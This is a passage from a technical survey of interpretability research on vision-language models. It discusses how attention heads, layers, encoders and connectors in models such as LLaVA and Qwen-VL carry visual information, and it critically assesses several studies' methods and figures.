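Adding this vector to the residual stream at the last token should make the model apply the relation without any examples. On pictures of objects not used to build the vectors, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 23.3% with the vector and 21.3% with examples, while OpenFlamingo-4B scored 11% with the vector and 9.4% with examples. The vector therefore helps about as much as the examples do. But both models are poor at the task, and the heads found in a model that usually fails may not be the ones a more capable model would use.

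Fu and colleagues then trained the vectors on 1,000 more pictures while keeping the models' weights fixed. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy rose to 72.2%, but this is weaker evidence about the heads, because training can add information to the vectors that the heads never carried. It does show that the rest of the model can use a relation well once it receives the right vector. Weighted combinations of vectors also helped with relations such as "above left", for which the researchers had built no vector. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 45.1% this way, compared with 28.7% when given four examples.

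### From attention weight to importance

A heat map of attention weights can show that a head in LLaVA attends strongly to one image patch when the model answers "cat". Inferring that the patch caused the answer requires several assumptions.

An attention head outputs a sum of transformed vectors, weighted by the attention weights.

The next premise, that the patch with the largest weight contributes most to the output, is true only if the transformed vectors have similar lengths, since the size of a contribution is $\|A_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O\|$. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a patch of empty wall and 0.1 on the cat, but the transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2. The wall contributes 0.06 and the cat 0.2, even though the wall is six times brighter on the map.

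The argument then depends on the assumption that whatever contributes most to a head's output has the most influence on the answer. But a large contribution can leave the answer unchanged, for the same reasons that a strongly active neuron can, so only an intervention can show how much a contribution influences the answer.

Finally, the map shows each visual token at the position of its original patch, but the token also carries information from other patches. The vision encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives the tokens, and the language model's heads mix it further. A head that attends strongly to a token in the corner may therefore be drawing on information about the whole picture.

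Intervening on some attention heads changes what a model describes. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) studied heads that attend to whatever a model is describing. They steered these heads' attention towards a chosen object and checked whether the response mentioned it. Steering these heads worked much better than steering random heads from the same range of layers.

A head's attention to the right place doesn't identify its job. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compared its groups of heads with a published ranking of gaze heads based only on where heads attend. Of the 32 heads it associates with reading the next item in a picture, 23 were in the top 100. Another group of 18 consists mostly of "binding heads", which work at a different step, and only 3 of its heads were in the top 100. When the study recalculated the ranking on its own images, that number rose to 6, because in those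 images the binding heads also attend to the shape the model is about to read.

### Visual attention sinks

The team that found the object-locating heads also found that strong attention to a visual token doesn't always mean the token is important. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) observed that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends strongly to the same image patches, mostly in the background, regardless of whether the current word is "knife" or "cup". Language models similarly attend to tokens with little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

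The resemblance extends to the tokens' internal values. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, both the visual sinks and the start marker have extreme values in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream. Other visual tokens do not, even when they receive a lot of attention. Kang and colleagues therefore defined a sink as a token for which

$$\phi(x)=\max_{k\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_k|}{\sqrt{\frac1D\sum_{m=1}^{D}x_m^2}}$$

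is at least 20, where $D$ is the number of coordinates. A sink thus has a value in one of these coordinates at least 20 times the token's root-mean-square value. The five neurons that LLaVA-1.5-7B cannot do without may help to produce or remove such values.

Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks. Performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random visual tokens reduced it substantially. They also measured the size of each visual token's contribution to the text tokens' residual streams, $\|A_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O\|$, and found that the sinks contribute much less than other visual tokens. A token can therefore receive a large attention weight and still contribute little, so attention weight is not a reliable measure of importance. This may also be why total attention to the image was a poor guide to which heads locate objects.

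If attention to the sinks is wasted, moving it elsewhere should help. Kang and colleagues took 60% of the attention on sinks, including sinks in the text, and spread it over the non-sink visual tokens, but only in heads that already put most of their visual attention on those tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, rose from 62.0% to 63.5%. When they redistributed attention in every head, the model produced no usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried.

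Attention to sinks therefore seems to serve a purpose in many heads, probably because a head's weights must add up to one even when it has nothing relevant to copy. Attending to a token that contributes almost nothing lets the head stay inactive, while moving that attention to the image forces it to add something. When Feucht and colleagues applied their matrix $L$ to one background token, it gave the word "outdoors", so some image tokens that look uninformative may store general information about the scene.

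### When a head has more than one job

The roles of attention heads overlap partly because models have few heads relative to the concepts they learn. The convolutional versions of CLIP, which are built on ResNet, use attention only in a final pooling layer. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out that these models have so few heads that each must encode several concepts. The study therefore splits the image vector further, into contributions from neuron-head pairs. Language models have more heads, but the 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5-7B are still few for everything the model can do.

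Labels also depend on the prompts used to find the heads. Feucht and colleagues' heads would look like text specialists if tested only on transcription, and like object detectors if tested only with questions about animals. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 29 of the 100 gaze heads are also among the text-reading heads, while about 10 would be expected by chance. In Qwen3-VL-2B, these heads also include 6 of 11 that other researchers had identified in its original language model as heads for picking items from a list. Some of these heads may have acquired their functions before the model received any images.

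Removing a head can also hide its role, because other heads may take over, as happened in several language-model studies that Mueller and colleagues cite. Removing a large group of heads, as Feucht and colleagues did, makes this less likely, since the group may include the heads that would take over. But the result then applies to the group, not to any particular head in it.

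## Layers

Heads that do the same job, such as the search heads in layer 19 of Molmo-7B, often lie at a similar depth. Researchers study whole layers to find out what happens at each depth. To answer a question about a picture, a generative model has to convert visual information into a usable form, move it to the text positions and turn it into a word at the last position.

Suppose LLaVA-1.5-7B receives the same photograph of the cat, with the question "What animal is on the mat?", and the cat covers 40 of the image's 576 patches.

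### Which visual tokens carry the object

Tokens other than the 40 cat tokens may also contain information about the cat, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong et al., 2024) tested this by replacing chosen visual tokens with an average token just before they enter the language model. The study used photographs with a single, small example of the object. It excluded those in which the model still named the object after the object was masked with noise, since the model could then guess it from its surroundings.

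The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's correct identifications that became wrong. The model had to describe the picture, say whether the object was present, or answer a question such as "What is on the bed?"

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
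| Highest integrated gradients | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

The drop of "over 70%" reported in the paper's abstract therefore requires replacing the neighbouring tokens as well as the object's own. Information about the object stays close to its place in the picture but spreads beyond its outline. It doesn't seem to collect in the few background tokens with unusually long vectors, which some researchers had suspected might summarise the whole image. Replacing those tokens spoiled at most 5% of the answers.

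LLaVA-1.5's percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions probably come from about 40 of the 4,318 images in the filtered dataset, because every one is a multiple of 1/39 or 1/41. The results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, appear to rest on several hundred images or more and show the same pattern. Replacing the object tokens spoiled 47% of its descriptions, and replacing their neighbours too spoiled 83%. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on three models. Both naming and locating an object depended on the object's tokens, but locating it did so more.

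### When the tokens become readable

This experiment changes the input, so it shows where the information enters the language model but not what happens to it in each layer. To study that, Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the visual tokens after every layer. In the example, they would check whether the logit lens decodes the token for a patch of the cat's fur as "cat".

They did this for 170 photographs with large objects and found the layer in each where the most object patches gave the object's name. On average this was layer 25.7 of 33, counting the input as a layer, and 23.7% of the object's patches gave the right name there. In Qwen2-VL-2B the average was layer 25.1 of 29, with 6.5% of patches. The percentages are hard to interpret because choosing the best layer for each photograph raises them, while accepting only the object's name lowers them by excluding words such as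 "diam" and "cross", which patches of a sweater gave and which describe its pattern. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) shows a similar progression for a plate, whose tokens give "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward.

It is surprising that this works, because LLaVA isn't trained to predict anything at visual positions. At text positions, a language model learns to predict the next word, so its vectors there should move towards words as they pass through the layers.

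The obvious conclusion is that visual tokens start out in some non-verbal form and turn into something like words in the later layers. But the logit lens can miss a clear meaning in an early layer, because it reads every vector as if it came from the last one. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared visual tokens with the vectors of words inside sentences instead. They ran about three million image captions through the language model alone and stored the vector of every word at eight depths. For a visual token $x_i^l$, they then looked for the stored vectors $r_{j,t}^{l'}$ with the highest cosine similarity,

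$$\cos\big(x_i^{l},\,r_{j,t}^{l'}\big)=\frac{x_i^{l}\cdot r_{j,t}^{l'}}{\|x_i^{l}\|\,\|r_{j,t}^{l'}\|},$$

where $t$ is a word in caption $j$. The layers $l$ and $l'$ don't have to be the same. A patch showing a tall building, for example, matched the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories.

Across 15 models and all layers, this method made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the model's input embeddings. The tokens were interpretable from the first layers on. At the input and in early layers, they most resembled the vectors that words have in layers 8 to 16, which already reflect what the words mean in context. This may explain why Schwettmann and colleagues, who compared converted patches in LiMBeR-BEIT with isolated words, found that the patches were no closer to suitable vocabulary tokens than random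 vectors were.

The 68% comes from a generous test. Krojer and colleagues gave GPT-5 the patch, its surroundings and the five best matches, and counted the token as interpretable if at least one match described something visible in the patch, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. They used the same test for all three methods, and GPT-5's judgments agreed well with those of human judges. But the new method chooses among words from image captions, while the logit lens can return any fragment in the vocabulary, so some of the new method's advantage may come from having better candidates.

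The logit lens may also fail in late layers, where it should work best. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that the lens decoded visual tokens in layers 26 to 28 as commas, articles and prepositions. After a component that the visual vectors shared with text was removed, the same tokens were decoded as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". So the layer at which visual tokens "become readable" depends heavily on the tool.

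### Blocking attention between positions

To find out in which layers information moves between positions, researchers can prevent some positions from attending to others. This technique, *attention knockout*, sets the score $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ zero in every head of the chosen layers. The other weights still have to add up to one, so they grow. If 20% of the attention from the word "mat" goes to the picture, blocking the picture increases the attention to each earlier text token by a quarter. Some of the damage to the model's output may therefore come from this increase.

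*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) used attention knockout on four LLaVA models and six kinds of question from GQA. The study blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.32 would be a change of −60%.

The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. Preventing the question from attending to the image reduced the probability by about 60% on average when the blocked layers were centred on layers 0 to 4. Blocking near layer 10 caused another drop, of about 21% for four of the six kinds of question and less for the others. Preventing the last position from attending to the question reduced the probability by up to 30%, mostly in the middle layers, but preventing it from attending directly to the image made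 hardly any difference. In the example, then, information about the cat moves from the picture to the words of the question, and from there to the position where the answer appears.

To explain the two drops, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues blocked different parts of the image. Patches outside the objects in the question accounted for most of the first drop, and patches showing those objects accounted for most of the second. They concluded that general information about the image reaches the question first, followed by the details needed to answer it. The order of the two drops is well supported, because both still appeared when they changed the number of blocked layers. The interpretation of the first drop is less secure, because there are usually many more patches outside the objects than inside them, so blocking them disturbs attention more. The first drop was also noticeably smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

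The layer numbers are approximate because each result comes from blocking several layers at once. With nine blocked layers, a result for layer 4 comes from blocking layers 0 to 8, and a result for layer 10 from blocking layers 6 to 14. The model may also pick up the same information before or after the blocked layers. *What's in the Image?* (2024) uses a variant that blocks attention from a chosen layer through the last one, which tests by what layer the model has obtained the information it needs.

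Neo and colleagues found a larger direct route in LLaVA-1.5. When they prevented the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours in layers 15 to 24, performance fell to 82% of its original level. Blocking this route in every layer reduced performance to 67%. The model therefore kept most of its performance without the direct route, which is consistent with information also travelling through the question.

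The difference in task is a plausible cause. Most GQA questions name the possible answers or ask for a yes or no, so the model only has to choose between words it already has or expects. Neo and colleagues asked for an object that the question did not name. The one kind of GQA question with a small direct effect was also open-ended, and asked where in the image an object was.

*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found that the route through the question, seen in LLaVA with still pictures, also exists in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that accepts sound and video. Preventing the question from attending to the sound and video caused large drops on every task, while preventing the last position from attending to them caused almost none. In this model, the large drops came in the middle layers.

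Direct attention to images can still affect a model's output in late layers, and sometimes makes it worse. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) used videos whose sound and images did not match. Blocking attention from the generated words to the images, especially in deeper layers, improved the models' understanding of the sound.

### When the answer appears

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used the logit lens at the last position to see when an answer forms. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the probability of the answer in lower case ("cat") rose from almost zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers, depending on the kind of question. It then fell while the probability of the capitalised form ("Cat") rose. The model has apparently computed the answer by about halfway through its layers, and some of the later computation determines how to write it.

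The logit lens is better justified here than at the visual positions because the model produces its next word from this position. The lens could still miss an earlier form of the answer.

Attention can only move information that exists somewhere, so the MLP blocks also need an explanation. In a separate test, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues zeroed the output of either the attention or the MLP blocks at the question's positions in nine consecutive layers. They then compared the ten most probable words at each of these positions in the final layer with those of the intact model. When the nine layers began at the first layer, zeroing the MLP outputs reduced the overlap by about 90%, compared with about 60% for the attention outputs. Zeroing nine layers is a drastic change, so we can't tell from these figures what the MLP blocks contribute.

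### Tracing stored knowledge

To answer a question such as "What sound does this animal make?" about a picture of a cat, a model needs a fact it learned in training as well as the picture. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson et al., 2024) uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for the layers that supply such facts in LLaVA and a multimodal version of Phi-2.

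Researchers had traced facts in language models by adding noise to the few tokens that name the subject. In LLaVA the subject is in the picture, and adding noise to all 576 visual tokens did so much damage that restoring a layer no longer helped. Basu and colleagues changed the question instead. Applied to the cat, their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of "meow" and all the activations.
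2. Replace "this animal" with "a cow", so that the model no longer needs the picture, and record the new, low probability of "meow".
3. Run the changed question again, but copy one layer's activation at one position from the first run, and see how far the probability recovers.

If the change lowers the probability to 0.05 and copying a layer's MLP output raises it to 0.60, that layer has an effect of 0.55.

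In LLaVA-7B, the effects were concentrated in the MLP blocks of layers 1 to 4. Basu and colleagues then tested Vicuna-7B, the same language model without images, on versions of the questions that named the subject in words. The effects were in layers 4 to 7 and appeared only when they copied at least five layers together, whereas copying one layer was enough in LLaVA. They concluded that multimodal models retrieve stored facts from earlier layers than text-only models do. Questions with a second condition, such as the year of a film, involved both early and middle layers.

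The difference between layers 1 to 4 and layers 4 to 7 could also reflect the role of the copied tokens rather than where the model stores its knowledge. The words that change, "this animal", refer to the picture and contain no fact about cats. Copying an early layer may restore that reference and let later layers look up the fact as usual. In the text-only model, by contrast, the copied position belongs to the name of the subject. This explanation would fit the attention knockout results, in which visual information reaches the question tokens in the earliest layers.

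Basu and colleagues provide further evidence by editing the weights of one early MLP block in LLaVA to correct its wrong answers to about 450 questions. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 for reworded questions, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Editing early layers also worked better than editing middle or late ones. Such editing is useful in practice, but it proves only that an early layer can control the answer. The procedure searches for an output vector that produces the desired answer, and such a vector may exist even if the layer did not store the original fact.

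Basu and colleagues also measured how much each position contributes to others through attention, taking into account the size of the vectors it passes on. The question's reference to the picture contributed most to the last position in layers 16 and 17, which fits the transfer in the middle layers found with attention knockout. Among the visual tokens, the last 36 or so contributed most to the question in the first layer. The researchers suggested that these tokens might summarise the image.

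Neo and colleagues tested whether the last row of visual tokens holds a summary of the picture by preventing those tokens from attending to the rest of it. Performance did not change, whichever layers they blocked. This is good evidence against a summary in their task, but the last row contains only 24 tokens, and their questions did not require stored facts. The tokens could also hold a summary that the vision encoder produced before the language model received them.

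### Dividing the layers into stages

Several researchers have combined such results into accounts of the whole sequence of layers. The most formal is by Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, who studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on the same six kinds of GQA question. At each layer, they averaged the vectors at the visual positions into one vector $X_V$ and those at the question's positions into another, $X_L$. They then divided the information that the two provide about the answer $Y$ into four parts:

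$$I(X_V,X_L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S.$$

The *redundant* part $R$ is available from either vector. The *vision-unique* part $U_V$ is available only from the visual vector, and the *language-unique* part $U_L$ only from the question vector. The *synergistic* part $S$ is available only from both together. For example, if the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two coins shows heads, seeing one coin gives no information about the answer, but seeing both determines it.

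Wu and colleagues describe three stages in LLaVA. In layers 0 to 10, vision-unique information falls quickly. Consolidation follows in layers 10 to 20. In layers 20 to 32, language-unique information rises sharply, reaching about 82% of the total at the end. They conclude that LLaVA translates visual evidence into language and then reasons in language.

"Language-unique" is a misleading name for this purpose because it refers to where information is, not where it came from. If information about a cat in the picture has moved to the position of the word "animal", it can count as language-unique. The question's positions also dominate partly because the model's design prevents the visual positions from receiving information from the question.

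The estimates have serious problems. The abstract reports synergy below 2%, but in the paper's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B it averages about 6%, and no task is below 2%. The total for each task is between 13.6 and 32 bits, although even 1,000 equally likely answers would require only 10 bits. An appendix defines $Y$ as a continuous score, which removes this limit, but the vectors would then have to predict the score almost perfectly to reach these totals. The formula in another appendix sets $R$ to the smaller of the two vectors' individual contributions, so either $U_V$ or $U_L$ should always be zero, but both are above zero in five of the six tasks.

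The paper's intervention does not settle the matter either. Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. If language-unique information came mainly from the image by this route, it should have fallen, but on questions about spatial relations it rose from 21.5 to 23.1 bits. They interpret the rise as compensation, but it might also occur if the measure did not track visual information. The stages are better treated as a description of trends than as measured quantities.

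The table compares this account with those based on interventions.

| Study | Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yadav and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B, 40 layers | 0–4: whole image to question | Around 10: objects to question; then question to last position | Capitalisation of the answer |
| Basu and colleagues | LLaVA-7B, 32 layers | 1–4: MLP blocks affect factual answers | 16–17: question to last position | No separate stage |
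| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1.6-7B, 32 layers | 0–10: vision-unique part falls | 10–20: consolidation | 20–32: language-unique part rises |

Huo and colleagues based their three stages on how domain-specific neurons are distributed across the layers of LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. Deactivating those neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's language model hardly changed its final hidden states, so their distribution is weak evidence of what each layer contributes to the answer. Yu and Lee (2025) name their stages after the functions of visual grounding, reasoning and answer decoding.

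The accounts in the table agree that visual information affects the question's positions in early layers, and that the last position receives the information it needs around the middle layers. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three studies used LLaVA models with Vicuna as the language model, and two used the same kinds of question.

The studies place the boundaries between stages at different layers, for several reasons. One is that the models differ in depth. Layer 10 is a quarter of the way through LLaVA-1.5-13B, which corresponds to layer 8 in a 32-layer model. The small first drop in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the mid-layer drops in Qwen2.5-Omni are also differences between models, although the Qwen experiment used different tasks too. The task probably explains why the last position sometimes attends directly to the image. The remaining differences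 come from the tools, which identify different things. One finds layers where blocking attention does damage, another finds layers that can restore a fact, and a third finds turning points in an averaged quantity.

### Readable but unused

If the logit lens gives "cat" at one of the cat's patches in layer 15, that does not by itself show that the model uses this information in layer 15 to answer the question.

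A reading from the visual tokens can't show which questions the model uses it for, because the reading is the same for every question. If the user asks "What colour is the mat?" instead, the visual tokens still give "cat" in layer 15 with exactly the same probability, because the picture comes before the question. *Encoded but Unused* makes the same point about its own readings, which depend only on the image.

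Experiments also suggest that visual tokens can be unnecessary in late layers. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues removed all visual tokens from the last 20 of the 40 layers of LLaVA-1.6-13B. Accuracy on their six kinds of question stayed the same, and the model took about 40% less time to answer. So the model didn't need whatever words those tokens would have produced in the last 20 layers to answer these questions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the logit lens works best near layer 26, after most of the visual information has moved to the question. Back-patching experiments copy late activations into earlier layers to test whether the information in them appears too late for the model to use.

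Neo and colleagues found that some background tokens in a photograph of apples gave number words in LLaVA-1.5, as if they stored the number of apples. Replacing those tokens at the input did not change the model's description, so the model did not need the original content of those patches. But the number words still appeared in later layers, so they probably came from processing inside the language model, and the model may still have used them.

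A layer can also matter when the logit lens finds little in its visual tokens. The logit lens finds little in the first few layers, but in LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the question's attention to visual tokens does the most damage there. LatentLens helps explain this by showing that early visual tokens can carry a clear meaning that the unembedding matrix does not decode.

To test whether LLaVA uses "cat" in layer 15, an experimenter has to intervene in that layer, for example by blocking attention from the text positions to the cat's tokens. An unchanged answer might mean only that the information had already reached the text positions in an earlier layer or could still reach them in a later one.

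### What an average over a layer hides

Attention knockout usually affects every head in a layer at once, though the heads may do different things. For instance, Kang and colleagues' method of moving attention away from sinks helped LLaVA-1.5-7B only when they limited it to selected heads. An experiment on whole layers would have shown the method's harm but missed this benefit.

Averaging over positions can hide the object a question is about. The cat in the example covers 40 of 576 patches, so it makes up only 7% of the average visual vector that Wu and colleagues would calculate. The other 93% comes from the mat and the rest of the room.

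Averaging over questions also hides differences between question types. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the final language-unique share is 82% overall, but 48% for questions about an object's category and 97% for those about its position. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues included only questions that the model answered correctly, so their curves don't show what happens when it answers incorrectly.

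## Encoder, connector and language model

Most experiments on layers start from the visual tokens, so they can't detect a mistake made before those tokens reach the language model. Suppose LLaVA-1.5-7B says that the mat under the cat is blue when it is green. The same wrong answer could arise because the vision encoder failed to record the colour, the connector lost it, or the language model received it and still answered wrongly, and each fault needs a different repair.

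### Measuring one property at four points

Researchers tell these cases apart by measuring the same property at the encoder's output, after the connector, inside the language model and in the written answer. They usually use probes for the first three measurements. The table gives invented results for three models that choose the mat's colour from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| | Encoder | After connector | Inside language model | Answer |
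|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 41% | 40% | 40% | 38% |
| Model B | 92% | 55% | 54% | 51% |
| Model C | 92% | 90% | 89% | 51% |

The main problem is probably the encoder in model A, the connector in model B and the language model in model C. Models B and C answer equally well, so an ordinary benchmark could not distinguish them.

Such averages don't explain individual mistakes. In model C, the probe inside the language model is right for 89% of the pictures and the answer is wrong for 49%. The probe must therefore be right and the answer wrong for at least 38% of the pictures, so the probe is right in at least 78% of the cases where the answer is wrong. To get the exact share, a researcher has to compare the probe and the answer picture by picture.

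A successful probe is also more informative than a failed one. If a probe recovers the colour inside the language model, the encoder and connector must have passed it on. If the probe fails, the colour may be missing, or the probe may be unable to detect it.

### Naming and counting

An early use of this approach, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), tested open models on simple tasks such as deciding whether two circles overlap. Linear probes found the necessary information both before and after the connector, but the models often answered wrongly.

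Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, applied the test at all four points. They averaged the vectors at each point, trained linear probes on the averages, and repeated the training with shuffled labels as a control. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Task | Encoder | After connector | Language model's output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
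| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Counting up to four | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

For breeds and species, nearly all of the drop occurs in the language model. Using a larger language model helps only partly. LLaVA-NeXT named 31.0% of dog breeds correctly with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 49.4% with a 34-billion-parameter one.

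Chandhok and colleagues suggest that training is responsible for the gap, because only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled photographs of the breeds in the test. Part of the gap may exist because LLaVA lacked training in matching names to breeds.

InstructBLIP has a different problem. On bird species, a probe on its language model's output scored 60.7%, but its written answers scored 13.0%. The language model retained much of the information needed to identify the species, but its written answers did not reflect it.

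### Encoders against complete models

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with their own encoders on six tasks, five of which needed no trained probe. Each model joined the language model Vicuna v1.5 to one of four encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 or an ImageNet classifier). Training changed only the connector, so each encoder was the same inside the model as on its own.

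One task shows a dot on part of an object, such as an animal's left leg, and four labelled dots on a second picture. The researchers tested the encoder by choosing the labelled dot whose patch vector was most similar to the reference dot's. They tested the complete model by asking it for the letter of the matching dot, and repeated this with a blank image to see how well the model did without the picture. The table gives the results with CLIP.

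| Task | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Matching points in one scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Choosing the closer object | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Matching parts by function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Matching art styles | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Finding the odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

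The picture improved the complete model's score by more than three points only for art style. The gap between encoder and model, averaged over the four encoders, ranged from about 15 points for matching parts of similar objects to 45.5 points for matching points in one scene.

To find the source of the gap, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues repeated their encoder tests after the connector and in each layer of the language model. On the four tasks they report, most of the information was still present. Learning up to ten extra input vectors for each task helped little, so the wording of the question probably wasn't the main problem. They then trained one module at a time on 5,000 examples per task, changing the same number of weights each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, though the gain was small for finding the odd object out.

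This is good evidence that these language models use pictures poorly, but the comparison favours the encoder. The encoder test supplied the positions of the dots, whereas the complete model had to find the dots and read their labels. Vicuna also had no training on images in these models. Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, three widely used models whose training covered all their modules, showed similar drops, so the lack of training can't be the whole explanation.

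The module that benefits most from training isn't necessarily the one causing the errors. Before training, the models favoured certain answer letters regardless of the image. Training the language model reduced this bias on most tasks, so some of its advantage may come from less biased guessing.

### Spatial relations and depth

Chandhok and colleagues report the opposite pattern for spatial relations such as "left of". Their probes did poorly at the encoder and connector, and the models' written answers were better than the probes' results. They conclude that models need better encoders for this task.

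But the language model can't get more information from a picture than the encoder gives it. If its answers are more accurate than the encoder probe's, either it guesses well from general expectations or the probe misses information the encoder provides. The probe may well have missed some, because it used an average over all patches, which makes it hard to recover where things are.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether probes on SigLIP, CLIP and SigLIP 2 could recover which properties belong to which object. Probes on a summary of the whole image scored at most 8.7% on paired counterfactual images, while probes that focused on a location scored between 93.5% and 99.2%. *Readout Blindness* (2026) likewise argues that frozen encoders retain spatial directions that are not reflected in the models' scores.

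The evidence against CLIP is stronger for detailed three-dimensional shape. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (Banani, 2024) found that DINOv2 encodes depth and surface orientation, whereas CLIP encodes both very poorly. CLIP's 85.2% on choosing the closer of two objects doesn't contradict this, since a rough estimate of depth is often enough for that.

### What the connector changes

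LLaVA's connector keeps a vector for every patch and makes each one longer, so the vector sizes don't force it to lose information. Other connectors compress the image. Idefics2's reduces 576 vectors to 64, and Qwen2.5-VL's reduces them to 144.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, compared the three. For each image $x$, they found the $k$ images with the closest vectors before the connector, $N_{\text{before}}$, and after it, $N_{\text{after}}$, and measured the overlap:

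$$R(x,k)=\frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}.$$

If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 0.67. The overlap was at most 0.62 for LLaVA, about 0.5 for Idefics2 and only about 0.1 for Qwen2.5-VL.

A connector can change which pictures are nearest neighbours without losing information. Suppose three pictures have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second picture is closest to the first. If the connector multiplies the first coordinate by ten, the third picture becomes closest to the first, but dividing that coordinate by ten recovers the original vectors.

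Retrieval of bird photographs shows the same problem with the measure. The score for finding a match among the five nearest images fell from 21.8% to 17.2% after LLaVA's connector and from 30.8% to 25.3% after Idefics2's. It rose from 11.7% to 26.4% after Qwen2.5-VL's, which had changed the neighbours most. The paper's text gives LLaVA's relative drop as 41.4%, but the relative drop from 21.8% to 17.2% is about 21%.

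Li and colleagues also trained a network $f$ to rebuild each patch vector $e_i$ from the connector's output $C(e)$, with the error

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\|e_i-f(C(e))_i\|^2.$$

On COCO photographs, the average error was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL. These figures are poor evidence about which connector loses the most information. The researchers standardised the vectors, so if the figures are averages per coordinate, always predicting the average vector would give an error of about 1. The network for Qwen2.5-VL would then have recovered almost nothing, even though the model can answer questions about pictures.

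The type of reconstruction network also matters. Li and colleagues used a simple MLP for LLaVA and transformers for the other two models. When they replaced the MLP with a transformer, the error rose from 0.05 to 0.24 on another set of pictures. They acknowledge that the reconstruction network may be responsible for some of the apparent loss.

Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. On a measure of agreement with human captions, LLaVA scored 74.0 for the quarter of COCO pictures with the largest errors and 87.0 for the quarter with the smallest. Idefics2 scored 40.8 and 66.1, but Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation between errors and scores. LLaVA also made more mistakes in answering questions when errors were larger in the patches that contained the answer, but not when they were larger elsewhere. Connector loss is a plausible cause, though unusual details could also be hard both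 to reconstruct and to recognise.

### Stored keys and values

Each layer of the language model stores the visual tokens' keys and values for later tokens to use. The values are the vectors that attention heads copy.

In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested the values in LLaVA-OneVision-7B on six tasks that involve outlining objects or matching points. The best values beat the connector's output on all six, scoring 46.1 to its 36.9 on matching object parts. The language model therefore makes some visual information easier to read, although choosing the best result from all heads and layers exaggerates the gain.

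The original SigLIP encoder also beat the connector's output on every task. LLaVA-OneVision's developers had trained this encoder further along with the rest of the model, which may have damaged it. The connector could also be responsible, because the researchers measured the trained encoder's output only after it had passed through the connector.

They then compared the values with the model's answers on the same examples. The last column is calculated from their results.

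| Task | Answer right | Values right, answer wrong | Share of wrong answers with right values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | 53.8% | 33.3% | 72% |
| Visual similarity | 79.3% | 18.5% | 89% |
| Matching object parts | 36.0% | 7.5% | 12% |

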